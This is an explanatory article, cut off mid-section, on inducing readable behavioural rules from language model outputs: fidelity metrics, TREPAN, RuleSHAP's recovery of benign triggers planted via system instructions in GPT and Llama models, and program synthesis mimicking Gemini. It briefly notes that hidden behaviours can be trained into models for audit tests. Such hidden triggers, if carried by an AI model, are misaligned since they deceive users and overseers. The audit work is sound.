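# Inducing explicit behavioural rules from language model outputs

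## What a behavioural rule is, and how it is learned and scored

A language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Rule induction is a way of describing such a model from its inputs and outputs. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the outputs, and searches for a behavioural rule, which is a short, readable condition on the input that predicts the output. An example is "Refuses when the prompt names a medicine and asks for a dose".

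People want rules of this kind because nobody can read a large model's habits off its billions of numbers, whereas a doctor or a regulator can check a sentence against new cases and argue with it. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), a doctoral thesis about much smaller networks, listed scientific discovery and validation among the motives, the latter because users who have to trust a system want to know how it arrives at its decisions.

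A rule found this way summarises a table of inputs and outputs. It may describe what the model is following or only fit the table, and the two cases can look identical until someone tests the rule on a new input.

### From recorded outputs to a rule

The steps are much the same for any behaviour. Researchers choose a set of inputs, such as real user prompts, benchmark questions or texts written for the purpose, and run the model on each. They then label each output with a category for the rule to predict, such as "refused" or "complied". A person, a keyword search or another language model may do the labelling, and the rule is fitted to any mistakes in the labels. Next, the researchers describe each input by predicates, which are yes-or-no properties such as "mentions a medicine" or "is longer than 100 words". A search procedure looks for a combination of predicates that predicts the labels.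 Finally, the researchers test the rule on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of the search.

A rule can only use properties that someone included before the search started. If a model refuses because of a prompt's tone and no predicate covers tone, the search will return the best substitute, perhaps a topic that angry prompts tend to be about, and this substitute may score quite well.

The number of possible rules also grows quickly with the number of predicates. Craven points out that n predicates give 3ⁿ possible rules when conditions are joined with "and", because each predicate can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. Twenty predicates give about 3.5 billion rules. Limiting rules to three conditions cuts that to just under 10,000, which is still a lot to try against a few hundred labelled prompts. Some will fit by luck, which is why researchers test rules on held-out data,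 and some add statistical bounds on overfitting.

Rules come in several forms. The if-then rule about medicines and doses is the simplest. A decision tree checks one condition at a time and branches on the result, so each path from the top of the tree to a final "leaf" amounts to an if-then rule (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026, *REASONX*). A weighted scorecard adds up points and predicts a refusal if the total is high enough. It might give two points for naming a medicine, two for asking about a dose and minus one if the user claims to be a nurse, and predict a refusal at three or more. RuleFit combines if-then rules with a scorecard by giving each rule a weight. A rule can also be a short computer program, which can count, compare and loop.

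The loosest form of behavioural rule is a written principle, such as "refuse requests that could help someone misuse medicines". Nobody can apply such a principle mechanically, so it needs an executor, often another language model, to turn the words into a decision. Any score for the principle therefore measures the principle and its executor together.

A rule of any form helps only if a person can understand it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe simplicity, meaning fewer features and fewer interactions between them, as the usual practical proxy for how easily people can understand a rule. Compactness measures simplicity by counting rules, conditions or variables. Attribution scores such as SHAP differ from rules because they rate how much each feature moved a prediction but do not by themselves predict what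 the model will do next.

### Rule extraction before language models

None of this began with language models. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, traces the field to the late 1980s. The networks of the time could be tiny, and Craven gives one small enough to check by hand. It has five yes-or-no inputs, x₁ to x₅, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The network adds up the weights of the inputs that are true and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 9. Three rules describe it completely:

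- yes if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true;
- yes if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false;
- yes if x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false.

There are 32 possible inputs. The network outputs "yes" on eight of them, and the rules pick out exactly those eight.

Methods for larger networks had to compromise. Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 method Craven counts among the first, limited the number of conditions in a rule. They tested each candidate by running the network on a couple of inputs, setting all features not in the rule to zero. This test could accept a rule that was too general, because an untested feature could still reverse the output. Gallant's later method used the network's weights to calculate the range of outputs possible under a rule. It accepted only valid rules, but it sometimes missed the most general ones.

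These extraction methods are white-box if they use the network's internals and black-box if they use only its inputs and outputs. The older literature calls the white-box approach "decompositional" and the black-box approach "pedagogical". *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits the pedagogical approach to a 1994 paper by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik. Their best-known algorithm, TREPAN, followed soon after.

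Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat the network as an oracle, a source of labels for any input the algorithm constructs. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's own outputs. It then grows a decision tree, always expanding the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree currently matches the network. So the tree grows where it is losing the most matches.

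Ordinary tree learners run short of data lower in the tree, because each split divides the examples again. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and uses the network to label them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split. The splits are "m-of-n" tests, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", and each tree had at most 15 internal nodes.

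Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that switch genes on), finding protein-coding DNA, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the true labels with C4.5, a standard tree learner.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
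|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks and had fewer internal nodes. For protein coding, the extracted trees averaged 10 nodes, compared with 155 for the C4.5 trees.

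Accuracy in this table compares a prediction with the truth, while fidelity compares it with the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. The two measures can differ. On promoters, the tree was right about the DNA 87.6% of the time but matched the network only 85.7% of the time. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever the tree and network disagree, so the number of errors they shared can be calculated from the averages. On promoters, the network erred on 9.4% of examples, and the tree made the same error on fewer than 4%. On heart disease, the network erred on 15.5%, and the tree made the same error on about 14%. The heart tree therefore represents its network fairly well, including its errors, while the promoter tree seems to classify DNA partly in its own way.

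TREPAN has to be adapted for language models because it generates examples by drawing a value for each feature separately. This works for rows in a table, but values such as "mentions a medicine: yes, is a question: no, is in French: yes" are harder to turn into a prompt, which a person or another model has to write. Scoring has changed much less. *J-Miner* (2026), which recovers compact rules from classifiers built on language models, still reports fidelity to the source classifier.

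### What a fidelity score is worth

Suppose a model refused 40 of 200 held-out prompts. A rule predicts refusal for 40 of the 200, and the model refused 30 of those.

| | Model refused | Model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 30 | 10 |
| Rule does not fire | 10 | 150 |

The rule matches the model on 30 + 150 = 180 of the 200 prompts, a fidelity of 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the constant guess "never refuses" matches on 160 prompts and scores 80% while explaining nothing. The rule still makes 20 errors, half as many as the constant guess's 40.

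Two other measures, precision and recall, cover only refusals. Precision is the share of predicted refusals that were real, 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of real refusals that the rule predicted, also 30 of 40 here. The two can differ, and each is easy to inflate on its own. For example, a rule that predicts a refusal for every prompt has perfect recall.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the table. Write TP for correct alarms, TN for correct silences, FP for false alarms and FN for missed refusals. Then

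MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

In the example, the MCC is (30 × 150 − 10 × 10) / √(40 × 40 × 160 × 160) = 4,400 / 6,400, or 0.69. A perfect rule scores 1. A rule that fires on 40 prompts at random would catch 8 refusals on average, which gives a fidelity of 68% and an MCC of 0. For the constant guess, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

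All these numbers depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose the same rule, with its 75% chance of catching a refusal and one-in-sixteen chance of a false alarm, is run on 1,000 everyday prompts, of which the model again refuses 40. It catches 30 refusals and raises 60 false alarms. Fidelity rises to 93%, but the constant guess scores 96%. Precision falls to a third and MCC to 0.47, although neither the rule nor the model has changed. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the score of the constant guess on the same inputs, and a rule tested on a set rich in refusals may be less useful on everyday prompts.

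Coverage, the share of inputs to which a rule applies, needs reporting for a similar reason. The refusal rule applies to 20% of the 200 prompts. Some methods return rules that make no prediction when their conditions aren't met. If such a rule covers only 2% of inputs, it can be right on nearly all of them and still be useless as a description of the model.

### The ceiling set by randomness

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. This limits how accurately any rule can predict the model's behaviour. If the model refuses a given prompt with probability p, a deterministic rule that predicts refusal will match a fresh run with probability p, and one that predicts compliance will match with probability 1 − p. The best a deterministic rule can do is the larger of the two. Randomising the prediction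 cannot improve on this, because a rule that predicts refusal with probability q matches with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is a weighted average of p and 1 − p.

Over a whole set of prompts, the ceiling is the average of these maxima. If the model always does the same thing on 150 of the 200 prompts and refuses with probability 0.6 on the other 50, the ceiling is (150 + 50 × 0.6) / 200, or 90%. A rule with 90% fidelity would then be as good as possible. If the model were fully consistent, a rule with the same fidelity would get 20 prompts wrong even though each had a definite outcome.

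Running each prompt many times gives an estimate of p, from which the ceiling can be calculated. Running the model only twice and counting how often the outputs match does not give the ceiling directly, because two runs match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only 0.52 when p = 0.6. In the example, two runs would match on 88% of prompts, and a good rule could match the model slightly more often than a second run does. Another option is to switch the randomness off by always taking the most probable word, but the rule then describes the model's most probable output rather than what users will see across repeated runs.

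Coarse predicates limit a rule's accuracy just as randomness in the model does. If a rule cannot tell apart a group of prompts and the model refuses 70% of them, no single prediction for the group can be right more than 70% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a surrogate tree, which is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. State and colleagues define its fidelity at each leaf as the estimated probability that the complex model gives the leaf's prediction. Running each prompt several times can distinguish the two causes. If the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with the same prompt, its behaviour on that prompt is random. If it responds consistently to each prompt but refuses only some of the group, the rule is missing a predicate and a better rule may exist.

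### Same outputs, different computation

A rule with high fidelity on held-out data, well above the constant guess and close to the ceiling, is behaviourally faithful, meaning that it gives the same outputs as the model. To be mechanistically faithful, it must also correspond to the computation that produces those outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates the difference with sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same sorted list.

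Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make the same distinction, using the term "explanatory" faithfulness. They take their formal definition from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer, on a given distribution of inputs. Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. Most behavioural rules have no intermediate values to compare, so this definition does not apply to them. They can still be true or false in a weaker sense, depending on whether the model is sensitive to the property the rule names.

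The three rules for Craven's five-input network match its output for every combination of true and false inputs. But the network computes that output by adding its weighted inputs and comparing the total with 9, not by checking three separate conjunctions. If x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0.8 and the rest are 0, the total is 9.2 and the network outputs "yes". The rules make no prediction, because they are written only for true and false values. Whether this matters depends on whether such inputs occur.

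Suppose every prompt about medicines in a test set concerns an overdose. The rules "mentions a medicine" and "describes an overdose" then have identical fidelity, and only a new kind of input, such as a question about storing insulin, would separate them. Language models always receive new inputs, so the difference matters. Vidal and Ferry discuss the general phenomenon, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. This is a central problem for rule induction, because when several rules fit equally well, fidelity cannot show which one the model follows.

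*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of summarising a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that predict jointly, on 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets. Because a forest's trees can be inspected, the researchers could check whether a summary used the same variables as the forest as well as whether it made the same predictions (its fidelity). No method was best on every criterion. In the classification simulations, the method that best matched the forest's use of variables selected the forest's most typical tree, while a different method had the best overall results on the real classification data. The researchers conclude that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest. Language models are much harder to inspect than forests, so there is little reason to expect fidelity to be a better guide there.

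Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal activations, components and weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its tools. Ablation switches off or neutralises a component to see what changes. Activation patching copies a component's activations from one run into another, say from a run on a refused prompt into a run on a harmless one, and measures how far the output shifts. Repeating this across many components can isolate a circuit, a small network of parts that together carry out a behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a property, such as whether a request is dangerous, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at a time, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. "Lenses" translate activations partway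 through the model into the words they seem to be leading to.

These tools support claims of different strengths. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it. Ablation and patching show cause and effect, but often only for part of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. All of them need access to the model's internals, which outsiders studying a commercial model usually lack, and they take far more time than running prompts.

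Looking inside the model does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness either. Olah built a tiny network that computes absolute values and trained a transcoder on it. A transcoder is a more readable substitute for a layer that learns to predict the layer's output from its input. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for that input alone, which the original network did not have. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single-step ones and still match the behaviour. An internal account can thus fit the outputs and get the mechanism wrong, just as a behavioural rule can. Barez and colleagues recommend intervening on the original model to address this.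 Researchers ablate the parts that the account names, check that the behaviour weakens, and compare the effect with that of ablating the same number of randomly chosen parts.

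## Recovering planted triggers from GPT and Llama models

Fidelity cannot distinguish between rules that fit equally well, but a researcher can test a search method by planting a rule for it to find. The researcher makes a model behave in a particular way under a particular condition, gives the model's inputs and outputs to the search method, and checks whether the method recovers the condition. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) uses this test to compare older search methods with a new one, RuleSHAP, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters). All five models date from before 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

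### From topics and answers to scores

Each model responded to prompts such as "Explain micro-algae for CO₂ absorption", on topics related to climate action, health and gender equality, three of the United Nations' development goals. Each model generated its own topics, and removing near-duplicates left between 4,179 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 10,544 (the smaller Llama).

A topic is a phrase, so Sovrano needed predicates to describe it. The model under audit rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, according to how texts on the web treat it. The scales include how common the topic is, how positive, negative or neutral its portrayal is, how controversial or technically complicated it is, and how many disciplines it spans. Dividing a rating by 5 gives a score between 0.2 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a predicate. For example, "common ≤ 0.5" is true of topics rated 1 or 2 for commonality.

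Seven more scores describe the answer. Ordinary software measures four of them: length in characters, sentiment, subjectivity, and the Gunning fog index, a readability formula that gives higher values to harder text. For the other three, a language model rates the answer from 1 to 5 for information overload, oversimplification and slanted framing. The search then uses only these numbers, 11 for each topic and 7 for each answer.

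### The planted triggers

A small program, the wrapper, controls what the model receives. It looks up a topic's stored scores and, if they meet a condition, adds a system instruction, which is text that a developer supplies alongside the user's prompt to shape the reply. Sovrano used three templates for this:

- **Univariate (one score).** Topics rated 4 or lower for commonality get an instruction to answer in one short sentence. Topics rated 5 get an instruction to write several paragraphs.
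- **Conjunctive (two scores).** Topics rated at most 2 for commonality and at least 3 for positivity get an instruction to write several paragraphs. If positivity is 4 or 5, the wrapper also asks for a subjective, negative slant.
- **Non-convex (a set with gaps).** This template keeps the conjunctive conditions and adds another. If a topic's rating for interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5, but not 2 or 4, the wrapper asks for convoluted language.

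Each condition should change certain output scores, and each pair of a condition and an affected score is one target for the search. Of the 14 targets, 3 are univariate, 5 are conjunctive and 6 are non-convex. Software computes the affected score for 6 targets, and a language model assigns it for the other 8.

For example, the wrapper can instruct GPT-4o to write several paragraphs when a topic is uncommon and fairly positive. Suppose GPT-4o rates micro-algae 2 for commonality and 3 for positivity. These ratings are converted to 0.4 and 0.6, the wrapper adds the instruction, and GPT-4o writes a long answer. If the positivity rating were 2, the wrapper would not add the instruction. Because tree-based methods place their cut-offs between neighbouring values, the search should return "common ≤ 0.5 and positive > 0.5" as a rule for long answers.

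### How RuleSHAP works

RuleSHAP extends RuleFit, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu described in 2008. RuleFit grows many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left, and turns the paths through the trees into candidate rules. It then predicts an output score by adding up the weights of all the rules that apply to a topic. A form of regression called LASSO chooses the weights w to minimise

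½‖v − Xw‖² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

Here v holds the actual output scores, and X is a table with a 1 wherever a rule applies to a topic and a 0 elsewhere. The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalizes the weights, with α setting the strength of the penalty, so rules that contribute little get a weight of exactly zero and drop out.

The other component, SHAP, assigns each input feature a share of a prediction. It uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. To calculate the share for commonality, SHAP compares the prediction with and without that feature, alongside various combinations of the other features, and averages the differences. To leave commonality out, SHAP replaces its actual score with a background value, here the lowest score in the data.

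Nobody can ask a model to explain the same topic with a different commonality, a difficulty TREPAN would also have with language models. RuleSHAP instead uses the model's output for the existing topic whose scores are closest to the altered ones. Sovrano offers no formal bound on the error this introduces.

The algorithm then has four steps, which it runs separately for each output score.

1. **Weigh the features.** If φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i for one topic, RuleSHAP calculates the mean of |φᵢ| over all topics plus its standard deviation. Dividing by the total for all 11 features gives a weight ρᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. Including the standard deviation helps features that matter a lot for some topics and hardly at all for others.
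2. **Grow the trees.** XGBoost, a widely used tree-growing program, builds 300 trees of at most five levels. At each level it draws about one feature to split on, and features with a higher ρᵢ are more likely to come up.
3. **Select the rules.** LASSO now minimises ½‖v − Xw‖² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ| / (rⱼ + ε), where rⱼ is the average ρ of the features in rule j and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weight is therefore cheaper for rules built from important features.
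4. **Rank them.** RuleSHAP orders the surviving rules by |wⱼ|. RuleFit would also multiply by √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of topics the rule covers. That factor is 0.5 for a rule covering half the topics but 0.14 for one covering 2%, so it pushes down rules for rare triggers.

Some made-up weights illustrate how this helps with the trigger for long answers. If the trees drew all 11 features with equal probability, a five-level path would include both commonality and positivity about 12% of the time. If SHAP gives each of these two features a weight of 0.25, the probability rises to 56%. The correct pair of conditions then appears in many more candidate rules, though often with irrelevant conditions attached. The third step penalises rules with these extra conditions more heavily. A rule that uses only the two relevant features has an average feature weight of 0.25, so the penalty is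 4α per unit of the rule's own weight. Adding a third feature with a weight of 0.05 lowers the average to 0.18 and raises the penalty to about 5.5α, so the longer rule must predict noticeably better to be kept.

For GPT-4o's answer length under the third template, which keeps this trigger, RuleSHAP did return "common ≤ 0.5 and positive > 0.5" as its top rule. That rule had a weight of 2,006, which means roughly 2,000 extra characters, while the second rule had a weight of 111. Several lower-ranked rules repeated the top rule's two conditions and added others, such as a limit on interdisciplinarity.

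### Exact recovery and functional agreement

Sovrano counts a rule as an exact match only if it concerns the right output score, uses the same features as the planted condition and has equivalent cut-offs. An exact match ranked first gets a value of 1, one ranked second gets ½, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these values over all planted pairs. Counting only first-ranked matches gives the share of pairs for which the top rule was exactly right.

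| Method | Univariate | Conjunctive | Non-convex | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.314 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.571 |

The five models had 14 pairs each, making 70 triggers to find. RuleSHAP ranked the exact rule first for 40 of them and RuleFit for 22. RuleSHAP's results ranged from 5 of 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11 of 14 for GPT-4o. Giving partial credit for matches anywhere in the top ten only raises the average from 0.57 to 0.63 for RuleSHAP and from 0.31 to 0.37 for RuleFit. The single trees probably failed because one tree has to divide up all the topics at once, which leaves extra conditions on most of its paths.

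The non-convex result is harder to interpret than the other two. A path through a tree can only select an unbroken range of a score, so no single rule can pick out ratings of 1, 3 and 5 while leaving out 2 and 4. Some of the six non-convex pairs, such as the one for answer length, don't require this because they reuse a conjunctive condition. But Sovrano also reports exact recovery of GPT-4o's readability trigger, which does involve the set {1, 3, 5}, so a rule for part of the set presumably counted as a match.

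Most of RuleSHAP's advantage comes from using SHAP weights to grow trees. When Sovrano removed the weights from that step, the number of exact recoveries fell from 40 to 13, the same as for a version of RuleFit that uses XGBoost without SHAP. Removing the weights from LASSO instead left 33. The SHAP weights were still a rough guide. For the univariate trigger, SHAP did not rank commonality first in GPT-3.5 Turbo or either Llama model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, RuleSHAP found one of the three univariate pairs, while RuleFit found two.

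RuleSHAP and RuleFit score almost the same on a second measure, which ignores how a rule is written. Sovrano uses the MCC to check whether the rule picks out the same topics as the planted condition. The median across models is 0.76 for RuleSHAP's top rule and 0.75 for RuleFit's. If a topic counts whenever any of the top three rules applies, the medians are 0.80 and 0.78. Sovrano calls this measure functional fidelity, although fidelity usually means agreement with the model's output rather than with a planted condition.

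The two measures rank the methods so differently because a rule can be wrong as written and still select nearly the right topics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 topics meet the planted condition, and a search returns that condition plus an unnecessary limit on controversy that excludes 10 of the 100. The MCC is still 0.94, but the exact score is zero. Sovrano reports that most failures were near misses of this general kind, with the right output or direction but at least one wrong feature or cut-off.

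Such substitutions are easy because the scores overlap. A topic rated high for positivity will usually be rated low for negativity, so replacing "positive > 0.5" with "negative ≤ 0.5" barely reduces agreement. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on problems with known answers and found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. When correlation was high, methods based on Shapley values did worse than a rival method, MAPLE. This is a reason to be cautious about RuleSHAP in particular, since its search depends on SHAP from the start.

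RuleSHAP's failures may also be worse than RuleFit's. An exactly recovered condition should have an MCC of 1, and RuleSHAP recovered many more conditions exactly. If the two methods still have about the same overall MCC, RuleSHAP's other rules probably matched the planted conditions less closely than RuleFit's.

An ordinary audit has no planted condition to compare the rules with, so an auditor could measure only how well they predict. The experiment suggests that the auditor could learn little from this about whether the rules name the right condition. RuleFit and RuleSHAP chose topics about equally well, but one named the right condition almost twice as often as the other.

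The size of that gap, however, depends on which outputs are counted. Of the 30 triggers whose effects were measured by software, RuleSHAP found 22 and RuleFit 17. Of the 40 whose effects appear in a language model's ratings, RuleSHAP found 18 and RuleFit only 5. Those ratings therefore account for 13 of RuleSHAP's 18 additional recoveries. Sovrano treats them as supplementary because the judging model may be biased. Without them, RuleSHAP still has the higher recovery rate, 0.73 compared with 0.57 for RuleFit.

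### The number of rules

RuleSHAP is meant to produce something readable, but it kept between 943 rules (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 2,316 rules (GPT-4o) per model. Sovrano gives these counts for all planted triggers and output scores together, and the method runs once for every template and output score. Each count therefore seems to pool up to 3 × 7 = 21 lists, which would average about 45 to 110 rules each.

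That is still far too many for a condition that takes one line to state. The total across all five models was 7,757 rules, 12.4% fewer than RuleFit's 8,857, so RuleSHAP improves the order of the list much more than its length. The problem comes from RuleFit, which the Alan Turing Institute says can produce large numbers of rules even with a penalty such as LASSO's. In practice an auditor would read only the top few rules. This would have worked very well for GPT-4o's answer length, because the first rule had 18 times the weight of the second. But the top rule was not an exact match for 30 of the 70 triggers, and an auditor could not have known from the list which 30.

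Other methods are designed to produce short lists. *SIRUS*, a software package for numerical and categorical outputs, keeps only the conditions that recur most often across a random forest, so its list is short and changes little when the data change slightly. Sovrano's comparison did not include SIRUS, so it is unclear whether finding the triggers requires lists as long as RuleSHAP's.

### What made the test easy

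The planted conditions use the same 11 scores as the search, so the correct condition was always among the candidates. Behaviour that wasn't planted might depend on something none of the scores measure, such as whether the topic names a country, and RuleSHAP could then find only a substitute. Sovrano acknowledges that having to choose the properties in advance limits how widely the method can apply.

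The scores were also free of error, which they would not be in practice. The wrapper decided whether to add an instruction by consulting the same stored ratings that RuleSHAP later received. Even if GPT-4o gave a topic an odd rating for commonality, that rating still matched the wrapper's behaviour perfectly. Without the wrapper, a model responds to the topic itself, and its rating only imprecisely reflects how it treats the topic. When Sovrano had 80 topics rated again with reworded questions, the ratings agreed exactly 87.5% of the time and were almost always within one point. A one-point difference is enough to move a topic across a cut-off, so some topics would end up on the wrong side.

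Another limitation is that the wrapper checked the condition and gave the model only the resulting instruction, such as to write one short sentence. The rule that RuleSHAP recovered for GPT-4o's long answers describes a real computation, but one carried out by the wrapper rather than the neural network. This set-up is realistic for some audits, since a company can build a product on someone else's model and add its own instructions. It is less informative about conditions that a network has learned in training, which researchers can test by training hidden behaviours into a model. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) examines the network itself with MechaRule, a method that ties its rules to individual neurons.

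The models followed their instructions unevenly, and some planted effects were weak. Sovrano measured these effects with distance correlation, which ranges from 0 (no relationship) to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. Under the univariate template, the correlation between commonality and answer length was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.15 for the smaller Llama. The correlation between interdisciplinarity and readability ranged from 0.06 to 0.85. When a model barely changes its answers in response to an instruction, the planted rule describes its behaviour poorly, so failing to recover that rule is not entirely the search method's fault.

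### The same models without planted triggers

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on answers the models gave without added instructions. GPT-4o wrote longer and easier text about common topics. GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama wrote harder text about controversial topics, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so about technically complicated ones. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, positive topics also led to more positive answers.

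For the smaller Llama, Sovrano tested the rules on held-out topics, using five random splits of the data. On average, 97% of the rules' effects had the same direction on new topics as on the old ones, which is good evidence that the patterns are not due to chance. The test is lenient, though, because a rule passes if answers are longer on average when it predicts longer answers, even if it predicts the length of individual answers badly. Correlations in an earlier version of the study suggest modest effects. The correlation between commonality and the fog index was about −0.22 for GPT-4o and Llama, and the correlation between technical complexity and the fog index was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the relationships are linear, these account for about 5% and 14% of the variation in readability.

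The study then used some of the rules to decide when to intervene. One rule predicted subjective answers from the smaller Llama on topics that were conceptually dense, uncommon and negative. It applied to 173 topics, under 2% of the total. When Sovrano told the model to write objectively about these topics, the average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15. Instructions to write simply lowered the fog index from about 19.5 to 14.6 in two other groups of topics.

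These changes are large, but they mainly show that the model follows instructions about style. An instruction to be objective would probably lower subjectivity on many other topics too, and a before-and-after comparison on the selected topics cannot show that density, rarity and negativity caused the subjective tone. Testing for causation would require pairs of prompts that differ in one of these properties and little else. Sovrano recommends such tests and advises treating the extracted rules as hypotheses for an audit until the tests are done.

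## Writing short programs that reproduce a model's answers

RuleSHAP could build its rules only from 11 scores chosen in advance. A program is less restricted because it can compute other features from the raw input. Language models now write code well, so a researcher can show one a table of another model's inputs and outputs and ask for a short program that reproduces those outputs.

Tey and Jiang, in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project, tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They described randomly generated houses by cost, floor area and distance to school, and asked Gemini whether to buy each one. With clearer variable names, the program they recovered is:

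```python
def recommend(price, square_feet, school_distance):
    if price < 150_000 and square_feet > 1_000 and school_distance > 0.2:
        return "yes"
    return "no"
```

It agreed with Gemini on 87% of 100 held-out houses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%.

Tey and Jiang don't report how often Gemini answered "no", so the recovered program can't be compared with the obvious baseline, a program that always returns "no". The recovered program returns "yes" only when three conditions all hold, which makes "yes" rare. If each condition held for half the houses, independently of the others, the program would recommend about 12 of the 100. It disagreed with Gemini on 13, so Gemini could have recommended at most 25. Always returning "no" would then have scored at least 75%, and might have scored higher than the recovered program. The true figure depends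 on how Tey and Jiang generated the houses.

The last condition is also odd, since most buyers would count a nearby school as an advantage. Gemini may assign lower values to houses right next to a school, but a few unusual houses in the sample could also have produced this condition.

In the other task, Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers. The recovered program always returns the second number. It matched Gemini 72% of the time, with an interval of about 63% to 80%. Tossing a coin would have matched about 50% of the time, so Gemini did favour the second position. Showing each pair in both orders would test this more directly. Repeating each pair in the same order would show how much of the 28% of answers the program missed is due to randomness.

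### Tests on programs with known code

Nobody knows Gemini's true rule for buying houses, so Tey and Jiang also tested their method on 11 small programs whose code they had, including ones that pick the winner of rock-paper-scissors, classify triangles and turn marks into letter grades. They removed any revealing names and measured the share of test cases on which the recovered program gave exactly the right output.

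The experiments used two set-ups. In the first, Qwen2.5-Coder, a small code-writing model with 1.5 billion parameters, received examples of inputs and outputs. At each training step it wrote eight candidates for each program, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write code like the candidates that passed the most cases. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model chose its own test inputs over up to five turns and revised its program as it received the answers. It was trained on 96 other programs.

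| Program | Examples supplied, before training | Examples supplied, after training | Own queries, before training | Own queries, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Season from month | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Character counter | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Grade calculator | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

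The average of 0.91 should be discounted somewhat because Qwen was trained and tested on the same 11 programs. Its training amounted to a separate search for each answer, with up to 800 attempts per program. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain one particular model, but it doesn't show that Qwen learned a skill it can apply to new models.

Tey and Jiang also report each program's score at its best training step, such as step 3 for rock-paper-scissors and step 35 for seasons, which favours lucky scores. If training produced 100 different programs, each right on 80% of all inputs and with unrelated errors, the best of them would score about 89% on 100 test cases. Choosing the step on one set of cases and scoring it on another would remove this advantage. The 0.61 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it uses the best of up to five turns. The write-up is also inconsistent about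 whether the training reward came from the supplied examples or from the held-out cases, which would not really be held out if they were used for training.

Some of the scores probably reflect very crude programs. Rock-paper-scissors has three outcomes, so a program that always returns the same one is right about a third of the time, which is what Qwen scored before training. On the character counter, untrained Qwen scored 0.69 whether it had 10, 25 or 50 examples, and the trained Llama model got the same score when it chose its own queries. Four identical scores from two models suggest a trivial program, perhaps one that always returns the same count.

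### Choosing what to ask

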